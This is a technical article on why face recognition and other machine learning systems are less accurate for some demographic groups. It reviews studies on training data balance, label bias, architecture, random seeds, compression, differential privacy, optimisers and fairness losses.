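Grother and colleagues at NIST said they had not analysed cause and effect, and that the reasons for the high false positive rates in African faces were unknown. They thought the Chinese results pointed to training data "or perhaps some other factor intrinsic to the development". They recommended that developers investigate more diverse data. If such data were unavailable, they suggested changing the loss function, citing a 2018 presentation by Idemia, one of the companies whose search algorithms had no detectable gap. NIST now says on its website that a group's under-representation in training data can raise its false positive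 rate, but does not attribute any particular algorithm's gap to this.

An audit can measure a gap, but it compares finished products that may differ in both data and design. To separate the effects of the two, someone would have to train Imperial's network on Yitu's photographs. If its false match rate for Chinese men fell from 100 in 100,000 to 3, the photographs would be enough to explain the difference. If the rate stayed at 100, the photographs would not be enough, and a rate in between would suggest that both mattered. Outsiders cannot run this test on products whose training data are secret, but researchers have run similar tests with public networks and photographs.

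## Changing the training data while keeping the model

Researchers who train their own networks can keep the design fixed and change only the photographs. If the gap between groups changes by more than chance would explain, the data caused the change. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, turn the usual explanation into testable predictions: training on more photographs of men or of women should make a system more accurate for that group, and training on equal numbers should give similar accuracy for both.

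### Training on one group at a time

Klare, Burge and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Face Recognition Performance* (2012), before most face recognition used neural networks. They sorted a large collection of photographs by sex, by race (Black, White or Hispanic) and by three age bands between 18 and 70, which gave eight overlapping groups. They compared six recognition programs. Three were commercial products, two compared faces by fixed rules without learning from examples, and one, called 4SF, was a program they could retrain.

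The researchers trained a separate version of 4SF on each group and tested every version on all the groups. According to a summary by Cherepanova and colleagues, training on one group alone improved accuracy for that group and reduced it for the others. Because the program stayed the same, these changes in accuracy came from the training photographs.

*Heterogeneous face recognition*, a dissertation that covers this work, reports that all six programs were less accurate for women, Black people and young people. Two of the six used fixed rules and had no training data, so training data cannot explain their lower accuracy for these groups. Either the photographs of these groups were harder to match, or the rules suited other faces better.

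### Eleven mixtures of men and women

Cherepanova and colleagues, who also tested the untrained extractors described earlier, varied the proportion of men and women in finer steps. They used the same balanced CelebA test set, with 14,000 photographs of 406 men and 406 women, and drew 11 training sets from photographs of other people in CelebA. Each training set had 70,000 photographs of 3,967 people, but the share of men rose across the sets from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

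They trained the architectures MobileFaceNet, ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152 on these sets. They paired each with two loss functions, CosFace and ArcFace, which train the network to keep different people's photographs well apart. A network identified a test photograph correctly if the other photograph with the highest similarity score showed the same person.

The table gives the percentage of photographs that two of the networks, both trained with CosFace, identified correctly.

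| Men among the people in training | MobileFaceNet, men | MobileFaceNet, women | ResNet-50, men | ResNet-50, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8 | 93.8 | 82.8 | 87.3 |
| 10% | 94.1 | 93.9 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| 50% | 96.1 | 94.0 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| 90% | 96.8 | 92.4 | 94.4 | 85.3 |
| 100% | 96.8 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 80.7 |

A model's accuracy for a group improves most when the group's share of the people in the training data rises from zero to a tenth. For MobileFaceNet, this change raised accuracy for women by 3.7 percentage points. Raising women's share from a tenth to a half added only 1.6 points, and training on women alone added nothing further.

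When the training set had equal numbers of men and women, accuracy was still higher for men, by 2.1 points with MobileFaceNet and 4.7 with ResNet-50. For all the networks, the gap closed only when the training set was about 10% men and 90% women. But it closed because accuracy for men fell, not because accuracy for women improved. With MobileFaceNet, accuracy for men dropped from 96.1% with the balanced set to 94.1%, while accuracy for women slipped from 94.0% to 93.9%.

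When the mixture changed, the total number of photographs stayed fixed, so each added photograph of a woman replaced one of a man. Doubling the training set to 140,000 photographs, half of them of women, improved accuracy for both groups. MobileFaceNet then identified 96.1% of the women's test photographs and 97.8% of the men's. Those two tests searched among women only and men only, which is slightly easier than searching among everyone, though the networks rarely confuse a woman with a man. Doubling the data therefore improved accuracy for women more than any change in the mixture did, but accuracy for men was still higher.

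A group can also be underrepresented in photographs even when it has as many people as other groups. In a second series of experiments, Cherepanova and colleagues kept 3,967 men and 3,967 women in every training set and varied the number of photographs of each person. One of these sets can be compared with a set that had fewer women but the same number of photographs of women (14,000, a fifth of the total). ResNet-50 identified 86.8% of women's test photographs when the 14,000 training photographs came from 793 women, but only 72.2% when they came from 3,967 women with three or four photographs each.

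The researchers trace this difference to a common training method that shows the network every person equally often, so it sees the few photographs of each woman again and again. Networks trained without this method performed better. The harm from the shortage therefore depended partly on a design choice, even in an experiment on data.

### How a random split can hide a gap

Developers usually test a network on a random part of the collection they trained it on. If the collection has nine men for every woman, so does the test set. Training on so few women makes the network worse at recognising them, but testing on so few makes each woman easier to identify, because almost all the wrong candidates for a woman's photograph are other women. Each woman could be mistaken for 405 other women in the balanced test set, but for only 40 in a test set of 365 men and 41 women.

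The two effects can cancel out. The table below gives ResNet-50's error rate for women divided by its error rate for men, so 1 means no gap.

| Men among the people in training | Balanced test set | Test set with the same mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 2.63 | 1.52 |

On the balanced test set, the network trained mostly on men is clearly the least fair of the three, but a developer who relied on random splits would think it slightly fairer than the other two.

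A shortage of photographs per person has the reverse effect. It hurts women in training and again in testing, where each photograph has fewer others of the same woman to match. When women supplied a fifth of the photographs, ResNet-50's gap was 19 points on the balanced test set and 46 points on a test set with the same shortage. A random split can therefore hide or exaggerate a gap, depending on which kind of data the group lacks.

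This problem arises when a system searches a gallery, but not when it only decides whether two photographs show the same person, because that comparison involves no other candidates whose number could affect the result.

### Equal numbers in other experiments

Most other experiments have used that simpler task and also found gaps after training on equal numbers. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, trained two networks from scratch, each on a different public collection cut down to equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of photographs. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, both networks were ResNet-50s, and the researchers tested them on four sets of photographs, including separate sets of African-American, Caucasian and Asian faces. Balancing the training data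 reduced the gap but did not remove it.

Their analysis also shows why adjusting the threshold cannot remove the difference between women and men. Photographs of two different women tend to score as more alike than photographs of two different men, while two photographs of the same woman tend to score as less alike than two of the same man. A different threshold for women would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The difference persisted when the researchers kept only photographs with neutral expressions, level heads or uncovered foreheads.

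In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam and colleagues trained networks on different mixtures of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. With equal numbers from each group, accuracy was 67.0% for African faces and 75.8% for Caucasian ones. When African faces made up 40% of the training set and each other group 20%, the figures were 68.7% and 76.8%. Accuracy also differed less across the four groups, with a variance of 9.6 instead of 10.9. In general, networks trained on extra African faces performed more evenly across groups than networks trained on balanced data.

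But the improvement is small, and accuracy for Caucasian faces rose even though the network had seen fewer of them. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The experiment does show that a gap of almost nine points can remain after the groups are equal in number.

Cherepanova and colleagues also compared their networks with people on a set of difficult recognition questions, and both did worse on the questions about women. However, people and networks had trouble recognising different women, so they may do worse for different reasons, rather than because the photographs of women are simply harder.

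### Synthetic faces

Real collections of face images rarely contain enough people from every group, and many consist of photographs taken from the web without consent. Researchers have turned to generated faces, which they can in principle produce in any mixture. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) generated 500,000 pictures of 10,000 invented people, spread evenly over race, age and sex, and trained a recognition network on them. They compared it with networks trained on two other synthetic collections, Vec2Face and HyperFace.

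Unfairness is measured here as the miss rate of the worst-served racial group divided by the miss rate for everyone. At a threshold at which one in a thousand pairs of different people matched, this ratio averaged 1.10 over five standard tests for SynthFaces, 1.28 for HyperFace and 1.53 for Vec2Face. These results appear to strongly support balancing.

However, the SynthFaces network was also much less accurate. It judged 76.4% of pairs correctly on average, against 88.4% for HyperFace and 93.5% for Vec2Face, on tests where guessing gives 50%. A ratio of miss rates tends towards 1 when a system fails for everybody. If a system misses 2% of true matches overall and 3% in the worst group, the ratio is 1.5. If it misses 60% overall and 66% in the worst group, the ratio is only 1.1, even though the gap is six points instead of one. The SynthFaces network also had more layers than the Vec2Face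 one, and the collections differed in size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of balance.

Balanced data can be difficult to generate. The generator learnt from about 50,000 real faces, and where a combination of race and age was rare among them, it tended to produce people who looked too much alike. Karpukhin and colleagues removed many of the near-duplicates, which made the groups less equal in size again. A network learns less about telling people apart from a thousand similar faces than from a thousand varied ones, so equal numbers of generated people may not give each group equally useful training data.

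Training on synthetic data can make the gaps between demographic groups much larger. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, trained networks on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 490,000 real photographs, and on VFace10K, which has 500,000 generated ones. Average accuracy on five standard tests was similar, at 94.8% and 93.9%. They also measured the share of true matches each network found in eight groups defined by race and sex. This share ranged from 98.8% to 99.8% for the network trained on real faces, and from 82.2% for Asian women to 94.9% for white women for the one trained on generated faces. Wu and colleagues did not try to balance VFace10K by group, so the comparison does not test balancing, but it shows that the choice of training data can greatly affect these gaps even when overall accuracy barely changes.

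VariFace is a synthetic collection whose makers tried to reduce differences between groups. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) gathered published results for 15 real and synthetic training sets on a test of four racial groups. A network trained on VariFace scored 95.9% on Caucasian faces and 91.8% on Asian faces, a gap of 4.1 points, which is about half the 7.9-point gap for CASIA-WebFace. But all 15 training sets, including VariFace, gave their best results on Caucasian faces.

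### Scarcity, wrong labels and proxies

Training data can cause bias in ways other than having too few examples. The labels, which are the answers the program learns to reproduce, may be wrong more often for one group. For example, if doctors underdiagnose a disease in poor patients, a program trained on their records will learn to do the same. The data may also contain proxies, which are details that reveal a person's group even when the program hasn't been told it. A first name, for example, can reveal sex.

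Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared these three faults by creating them deliberately, using five tabular datasets and two datasets of medical images. To create scarcity, they deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, for instance by recording well-paid women as badly paid. They did not change the test data.

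They measured the gap as

EO = P(predicted favourable | advantaged group, truly favourable) − P(predicted favourable | disadvantaged group, truly favourable).

An EO of 0.20 means the model recognises a favourable case 20 percentage points more often in the advantaged group. The table gives the average EO over ten runs, in percentage points. The last column shows how well a program could predict a person's group from the other information, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

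| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group deleted | 20% of favourable labels changed | All changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| High income, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Low violent crime, non-white | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
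| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Disease on chest X-ray, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin condition, dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Deleting the whole group clearly widened the gap in only two of the eight cases, income by sex and chest X-rays. Changing all the favourable labels widened it in seven, often greatly. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation and that wrong labels do more harm.

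Label bias did the most damage where the data contained strong proxies, meaning details that indicate which group a person belongs to. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups deserve a loan and look identical on paper, and someone changes 80 of the second group's labels to "refuse". A program that cannot tell the groups apart approves everyone, because 120 of the 200 labels are still "approve". With the same labels, if a proxy such as a postcode reveals the group, the program refuses everyone in the second group, because only 20 of that group's 100 labels are "approve". When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from the income data, label bias had less effect.

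They also found that adding data from a group can widen the gap if the labels are bad. When 20% of favourable labels were changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight cases than including it. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't justify leaving people out, but they do suggest caution about adding carelessly labelled data.

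The conclusion about scarcity may not apply to face recognition, which is not among these tasks. A model can do without examples from a group if the rule it learns from everyone else also fits that group. What a network learns from men about the link between education and income may apply fairly well to women, but what it learns about telling men apart may help less, since facial hair is one of the clues. In Cherepanova's experiment, leaving women out of the training data lowered ResNet-50's accuracy for women by more than seven points compared with the balanced set.

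Both sets of results show a difference between having few records from a group and having none. When Ceccon and colleagues kept a fifth of the women's records, the income gap was 9 points, almost the same as with all of them. It rose to 21 points only when they deleted all the women's records. Likewise, Cherepanova's networks gained most from the first tenth.

Ceccon and colleagues treated the original labels as true in both training and testing, which also limits what the experiment can show about labels. Arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol, so the 17-point gap in the reoffending data may already be distorted before anyone changes a label.

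### Poorer photographs

A fourth fault, which Ceccon and colleagues did not test, is that the photographs of one group may be darker, blurrier or taken from worse angles. Balancing the number of photographs does not correct this. Two tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that the same fault in a test set can distort the measured gap between groups. The first test set balances the number of people and photographs in each group, and the second also balances head pose, image quality and brightness. A network trained on CASIA-WebFace had a gap of 5.0 points between its best and worst groups on the first set and 1.0 on the second. The photographs in the two sets differ in other ways, and the second set was easier overall, so pose, quality and brightness may not account for the whole difference.

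Generated faces allow a more direct test, because a researcher can change the lighting on a face and leave the rest alone. *GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, Fahad and colleagues, 2025) did this with 10,000 faces divided equally among five racial groups, and still found differences in accuracy. It attributes 42% of the remaining gap to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression. The method is promising, but these percentages are not reliable. They add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the network or its training data, and the paper does not explain how it ruled those out. It also gives the largest gap as 6.3 points, while its figures for the separate groups differ by at most 4.4.

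A gap that survives balancing is therefore hard to interpret. A training set with equal numbers of men and women may still have worse photographs of women, more mistakes about who is in them, or less variety among the women. The test photographs of women may also be harder to match, whatever the network has learnt. Dooley and colleagues, for example, regard such gaps as a reason to look for the cause in the architecture, but to show that the architecture contributes, researchers have to change it and keep the photographs the same.

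## Changing the model while keeping the training data

Dooley and colleagues tested whether architecture affects the gap between men and women in face recognition. They trained 29 architectures, ranging from older convolutional networks to transformers, on the same photographs. The photographs came from subsets of CelebA and of VGGFace2, a larger collection showing about 9,000 people, and each subset was balanced between men and women.

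They trained each architecture 9 to 13 times with different combinations of loss function, optimiser and learning rate, which sets how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step. This made 355 training runs in total.

### Rank disparity

A test photograph's rank is the number of pictures of other people that are more similar to it than the closest picture of the same person, so a correct identification has rank 0 and any higher rank counts as an error. The researchers' main measure of unfairness was

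rank disparity = |average rank of men's photographs − average rank of women's photographs|.

A few bad failures can dominate this measure. Suppose that 99 of 100 photographs of men have rank 0 and the last has rank 200, while 90 of 100 photographs of women have rank 0 and ten have rank 1. The average rank is 2 for men and 0.1 for women, so the system seems to perform worse on men, although it makes ten times as many errors on women. Dooley and colleagues note in a summary of their work that the best architecture often depends on the measure of fairness.

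Among networks with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2, so choosing the most accurate network does not necessarily give the smallest disparity. The true correlations may be stronger, because chance differences between runs weaken the measured ones. On VGGFace2, the most accurate networks did have low disparity. The number of weights in a network did not correlate significantly with any of the fairness measures.

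### Searching for a fairer network

Dooley and colleagues then used a program to search for a network with both low error and low disparity. They started from DPN, a convolutional architecture that had the lowest error on both collections. DPN repeats a block of three operations, and the program could choose each operation from nine kinds of convolution, which gives 9³ = 729 possible architectures. It also chose the loss function, optimiser and learning rate. After each trial, it used the results so far to predict which settings to try next.

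The search produced one new network for VGGFace2 and three for CelebA. The table compares them with existing networks. The last two columns show the results after the researchers added an older remedy, in which they deliberately mislabelled some training photographs of the group the network recognises better.

| Training photographs | Network | Error | Rank disparity | Error with mislabelling | Rank disparity with mislabelling |
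|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | New (301) | 3.66% | 0.23 | 4.95% | 0.18 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 | 5.87% | 0.32 |
| VGGFace2 | ReXNet | 4.09% | 0.27 | 5.73% | 0.45 |
| CelebA | New (000) | 3.25% | 2.18 | 5.20% | 0.03 |
| CelebA | New (010) | 4.14% | 2.27 | 12.27% | 5.46 |
| CelebA | New (680) | 3.22% | 1.96 | 12.42% | 4.50 |
| CelebA | Existing ArcFace model | 11.30% | 4.60 | 13.56% | 2.70 |

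On CelebA, the new networks were clearly better than the existing ArcFace model on both measures. On VGGFace2, the new network's advantage over DPN was small, and its error was slightly higher. (Another table in the paper gives DPN's error as 3.98%, which would make the new network the more accurate one.)

One new CelebA network reached a disparity of only 0.03, but this required changing the training labels as well as the design. The same label change more than doubled the disparity of the other two new CelebA networks, so it does not reliably reduce disparity.

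On VGGFace2, the new network narrowed the gap between men and women, but its error rate for women was still more than twice its rate for men. The paper also reports how far the ratio of men's error rate to women's was from 1, which was 0.58 for the new network and 0.65 for DPN. If half the test photographs showed women, the error rates would be about 2.2% for men and 5.2% for women with the new network, and 2.1% and 5.9% with DPN.

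The new networks also did well on photographs from other collections. On a test of people of different ages, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was 18.8 points for the new VGGFace2 network, compared with 21.1 and 22.5 points for two versions of DPN. To look for a reason, the researchers trained a small classifier to guess a person's sex from the numbers in each network's last layer. It was right 86% to 91% of the time with DPN and 70% with the new network. The new network apparently relies less on sex to tell people apart, but this does not show that the gap narrowed for that reason.

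### What the experiment shows about architecture

Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves", but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Networks trained on the same photographs can differ only because of design or chance. However, if the collection's photographs of women are harder to match, as earlier experiments suggest they can be, every network may be less accurate for women, and the architecture may only make that gap larger or smaller.

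The loss function, optimiser and learning rate also varied, and the paper does not separate their effects from that of the architecture. An earlier version, *On the Importance of Architectures and Hyperparameters for Fairness in Face Recognition*, credited both the architectures and these other settings, known as hyperparameters.

Changing the other settings can have a large effect. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test where guessing gives 50%, DPN scored 93.0% after training with the SGD optimiser and 78.7% with AdamW. The new network scored 96.6%. Changing DPN's optimiser, and possibly its learning rate, therefore affected accuracy more than replacing the SGD-trained DPN with the new network.

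The best architectures also differed between the two collections of photographs, which suggests that a network's bias depends on the photographs as well as on its architecture.

Chance also affects the results, because every training run uses a random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The researchers repeated training with three seeds only for the new networks and the best existing ones. Results for some architectures, including VoVNet and DenseNet, varied widely between seeds, so a ranking based on single runs could easily change.

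### How much gaps change with the random seed

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained the same small network many times on the same data to measure this kind of variation. One task was to predict from US census records whether a person earned at least $50,000. Overall performance varied little between runs, but the gap between men and women varied much more.

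To find out what caused the variation in gaps between runs, the researchers changed one random choice at a time in sets of 50 runs. When the runs started from different weights but saw the examples in the same order, their gaps rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they started from the same weights but saw the examples in different orders, the correlation was 0.04. The order of the examples therefore caused most of the variation, and the examples seen most recently had the largest effect.

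The gap even changed noticeably from one pass through the data to the next. Its spread over the later passes of a single run closely matched its spread over 200 separate runs. For a network like this, a developer can therefore estimate the variation between runs from a single run.

Chance differences between training runs can affect the gap in error rates between groups more than a deliberate design change does. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with 460 hours of recordings. They varied how strongly the model condensed the sound before turning it into text, from 168 units per ten seconds down to 63, and repeated training with different random seeds. They measured the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate.

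For ethnic groups, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap and the design change for 8.3%. The design change accounted for most of the variation for gender (87.5%) and age (90.8%). These percentages are rough because they come from nine runs, with three seeds for each of three settings.

The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. The error rates of six runs with different random seeds differed by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on a more varied collection. Among Black speakers, for whom the model performed worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual margin of error, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

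A difference between two systems is worth interpreting only if it is larger than the random seed alone would usually produce. If the gap has standard deviation σ between seeds, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation √2σ, and about 95% of chance differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2σ, or 2.77σ. For the gap between ethnic groups, σ was 0.108, so two systems trained once each would have to differ by more than 0.30. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed on most measures, but not all.

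Other studies have found less variation. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that differences between seeds were small compared with differences between methods on every dataset except one, which had only 400 test records. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) used 20 seeds to repeat a bias correction in a program that identifies struggling students. Among the age groups, only the smallest had results that changed between seeds, and its false positive rate varied by no more than 0.005. The correction used logistic regression, whose loss normally has a single lowest point, so different runs produce nearly the same model.

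The same kind of model can also vary more between seeds on one dataset than on another. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested networks that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. On one dataset, the gap measure changed by 0.0006 between seeds. On another, it changed by up to 0.005, about as much as attempts to reduce the bias changed it. No single threshold will therefore work for every study.

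### Later comparisons of architectures

No independent team appears to have repeated the full experiment by Dooley and colleagues, but others have compared smaller sets of architectures. *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that predict gender from a face, with several loss functions and seven test collections. The paper's clearest test of architecture used a small convolutional network trained from scratch. Adding residual connections made the network more accurate for women and less accurate for men.

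The direction of the gap also depended on the test photographs. The same model favoured men on some gender-balanced collections of famous people but favoured women on others. A design change that reduces the gap on one collection could therefore widen it on another.

Comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers have given opposite results. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tested systems that detect when someone holds a photograph or mask up to a camera. On people from a group missing from the training data, a transformer wrongly rejected 2.89% of genuine faces, and a convolutional network's rate was 3.6 times as high. In *Faces of Fairness* (2025), which tested recognition of facial expressions, a transformer was the most biased model and convolutional networks were among the less biased.

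The two studies involve different tasks, so both results may be right. But the transformer in the first study had already been trained on a large collection of images, and the paper doesn't show how much of the transformer's advantage came from that training. To test the architecture alone, researchers would have to give both networks the same earlier training.

In some applications, the choice of architecture has little effect on bias. The four architectures in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* had nearly the same gap between richer and poorer students, from 0.018 to 0.023, where 0 means no gap.

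Larger models are not reliably fairer. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. For Google's Gemma 3, the average accuracy gap between groups was 10.5 points in the smallest version, 2.1 in the middle one and 3.2 in the largest. For LLaVA-1.6, the gap grew with size, from 3.9 to 5.7 and then 7.3 points.

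*Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) describes another automated search, which selects both a network and the mixture of groups in each batch of training examples. This may be a sensible way to build a fairer system, but because both change together, we can't tell from the result how much the architecture contributed.

### Why rare examples suffer first

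Many design changes harm small groups most, and a model with a single weight shows why. Suppose that the right answer is 0 for 90 training examples and 1 for the other 10, and that the model gives the same answer, *w*, to all of them. The mean squared error is

0.9*w*² + 0.1(1 − *w*)²,

which is lowest at *w* = 0.1. The common group's loss is then 0.01 and the rare group's is 0.81.

At this point, a slight increase in *w* raises the common group's loss at a rate of 0.2 and lowers the rare group's at a rate of 1.8. Training stops here because the two effects balance when weighted by group size (90 × 0.2 = 10 × 1.8). The rare group has one-ninth as many examples, so at this balance any small change in *w* affects its loss about nine times as much as the common group's.

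The argument extends to networks with many weights. If the weights change by a small amount of total size *d*, a group's loss rises by at most about

*gd* + ½λ*d*²,

where *g* is the steepness of the group's loss and λ is its greatest curvature, meaning how quickly that steepness changes. When two groups pull the weights in opposite directions, the smaller group has the larger *g*, as in the example. A large network can sometimes fit every training example, which makes *g* close to zero for both groups. The curvature then matters more, and it can also be greater for a group whose examples the model finds difficult.

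The results of Ganesh and colleagues fit this account. In the census data, women with high incomes were the rarest of the four combinations of sex and income. Later in training, the share of these women whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other group. The last few batches of examples shift the weights slightly, and predictions for the rare group are the most likely to change.

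An example can be rare without belonging to a minority group. A woman with a high income, for instance, can be rare in a dataset with many women. Results can also be worse for unusual examples like this from a large group.

### Compressing a trained network

Developers often compress a finished network so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning sets many weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, which rounds it slightly.

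In the one-weight model, pruning changes *w* from 0.1 to 0. The common group's loss falls from 0.01 to 0, while the rare group's rises from 0.81 to 1. The average loss rises only from 0.09 to 0.10, so a developer who looks only at the average might not notice that pruning made the model worse for the rare group.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Sara Hooker and colleagues pruned networks that judged from CelebA photographs whether a person had blond hair. Overall accuracy changed little, but the additional errors fell disproportionately on groups that were under-represented in the data. Blond men, for example, make up less than 1% of CelebA's training photographs. The training data were the same before and after pruning, so the pruning caused the extra errors, but the shortage of photographs of some groups helped determine which groups were most affected.

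Language models show a similar pattern across languages. In 2024 Kelly Marchisio and colleagues tested quantised versions of multilingual models and found that performance fell most in languages not written in the Latin alphabet, a difference that an average over languages would hide. The usual automatic tests greatly understated the damage. In Japanese they showed an average drop of 1.7%, but the drop was 16.0% when people judged answers to realistic requests.

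Compression does not always widen a gap. Rounding *w* up from 0.1 would help the rare group in the example and harm the common one. Pruning is more likely to harm rare groups because it always moves weights towards zero, and weights that matter for only a few examples tend to be small.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model, which makes it harder to recover private details from the model. The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how the optimiser uses the gradient. It calculates a separate gradient *g* for each example and shrinks it if it exceeds a limit *C*:

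*g* → *g* · min(1, *C*/|*g*|).

It then adds the gradients together and adds random noise, with a size proportional to *C*.

Even without the noise, the limit can harm the rare group. In the one-weight model, the gradients at *w* = 0.1 are 0.2 for each common example and −1.8 for each rare one. A limit of 0.5 doesn't change the common gradients but shrinks the rare ones to −0.5. The two groups' total gradients no longer cancel, so *w* falls until 90 × 2*w* = 10 × 0.5, which gives *w* ≈ 0.028. The rare group's loss rises from 0.81 to about 0.95. The noise then moves the weight at random, which again affects the rare group's loss more.

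Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov reported this problem in 2019, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. Training a gender classifier with DP-SGD instead of without privacy protection reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces, which were rare in the training data, than for lighter-skinned ones, widening the gap between them. They found similar effects in other image tasks and in judging the sentiment of text, and traced them to both the limit DP-SGD places on gradients and the noise it adds.

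This harm to rare groups is hard to avoid entirely, because a rare group depends on each of its few members having a large influence on the model, and differential privacy restricts that influence. But the harm also depends on the rest of the design. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* compares ordinary training with training that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss, across four tasks. Privacy protection widened the gaps between groups under ordinary training but narrowed them when training concentrated on the worst-off group. The paper attributes the narrowing to the noise added for privacy, which keeps the model from fitting its training examples too closely, a particular risk when training concentrates on a small group.

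### Choosing an optimiser

The standard optimiser, SGD, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adaptive optimisers such as RMSProp and Adam also divide each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients, so the steps vary less in length.

*Some Optimizers are More Equal* (Kolahdouzi, Gunes and Etemad, 2025) analyses a simplified model mathematically and finds that the choice of optimiser affects group fairness, especially when one group is much smaller than the other. In this model, RMSProp is more likely than SGD to reach a fairer solution. The proposed reason is that scaling the gradients makes the updates from different groups more alike. The paper also proves, under certain conditions, a limit on how much one step can widen the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. This limit is no higher for adaptive optimisers than for SGD.

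But more equal updates do not always give a fairer result. Suppose that RMSProp trains the one-weight model on one example at a time and uses only the latest gradient in its average. Every example then moves *w* by the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. The 90 common examples outweigh the 10 rare ones, and *w* ends up near 0 instead of 0.1. The scaling removes the rare group's only advantage, its larger gradients, much as the limit in DP-SGD does. Real optimisers average over many steps, so the effect is usually weaker.

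Tan and colleagues tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets and found that the optimiser and any pretraining affected gaps between groups more than network depth or batch size did. The better optimiser varied by dataset, with SGD ahead on CelebA and Adam ahead on a collection of skin disease photographs. Developers therefore need to test several optimisers on their own task, repeating each test with different random seeds.

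This tuning matters when researchers evaluate remedies for bias. Tan and colleagues found that most specialised methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary network. Researchers who tune their own method carefully but leave the ordinary network at default settings could mistake the benefit of tuning for the benefit of their method.

### Loss functions that target the gap

A developer can also add a fairness penalty to the loss function. Tan and colleagues tested GapReg, which penalizes differences between groups. On the task of classifying whether people in CelebA had wavy hair, ordinary training gave an accuracy gap between men and women of 6.76 points, with a standard deviation of 0.34 over five runs. GapReg reduced the average gap to 5.90 points but lowered overall accuracy by about one point. On another dataset, Facet, it increased the accuracy gap from 4.31 to 6.26 points, though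 it made the two groups' rates of positive predictions, another measure of fairness, more equal.

*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss called DeSCon, meant to reduce differences between demographic groups in false matches. The standard ArcFace loss draws each photograph towards a central point for that person and away from other people's central points. It does not directly compare photographs with each other, although the finished system does.

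DeSCon adds that comparison. For a photograph *a* and another photograph *p* of the same person, the additional loss is

−log( e^(*s* cos(*a*, *p*)) / Σ e^(*s* cos(*a*, *x*)) ),

where cos measures the similarity of two photographs and *s* is 64. The sum covers the other photographs of the same person in the batch and a selection of photographs of other people. In the version called DeSCon-Hard, the selection is the ten most similar photographs of other people from the same ethnic group.

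The exponential concentrates this loss on the most similar pairs of strangers. If two strangers have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to photograph *a*, the loss pushes the first away about e^(64 × 0.1) ≈ 600 times as hard as the second. DeSCon-Hard restricts each comparison to one ethnic group, so it applies this pressure within every group, including those whose members the network tends to confuse.

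The researchers trained ArcFace and DeSCon on the same 1.3 million photographs, balanced across four ethnic groups. They measured the gap in false match rates with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when all the false matches occur in one group.

| Test set | Layers | Gap with ArcFace | Gap with DeSCon-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFW | 50 | 0.637 | 0.577 |
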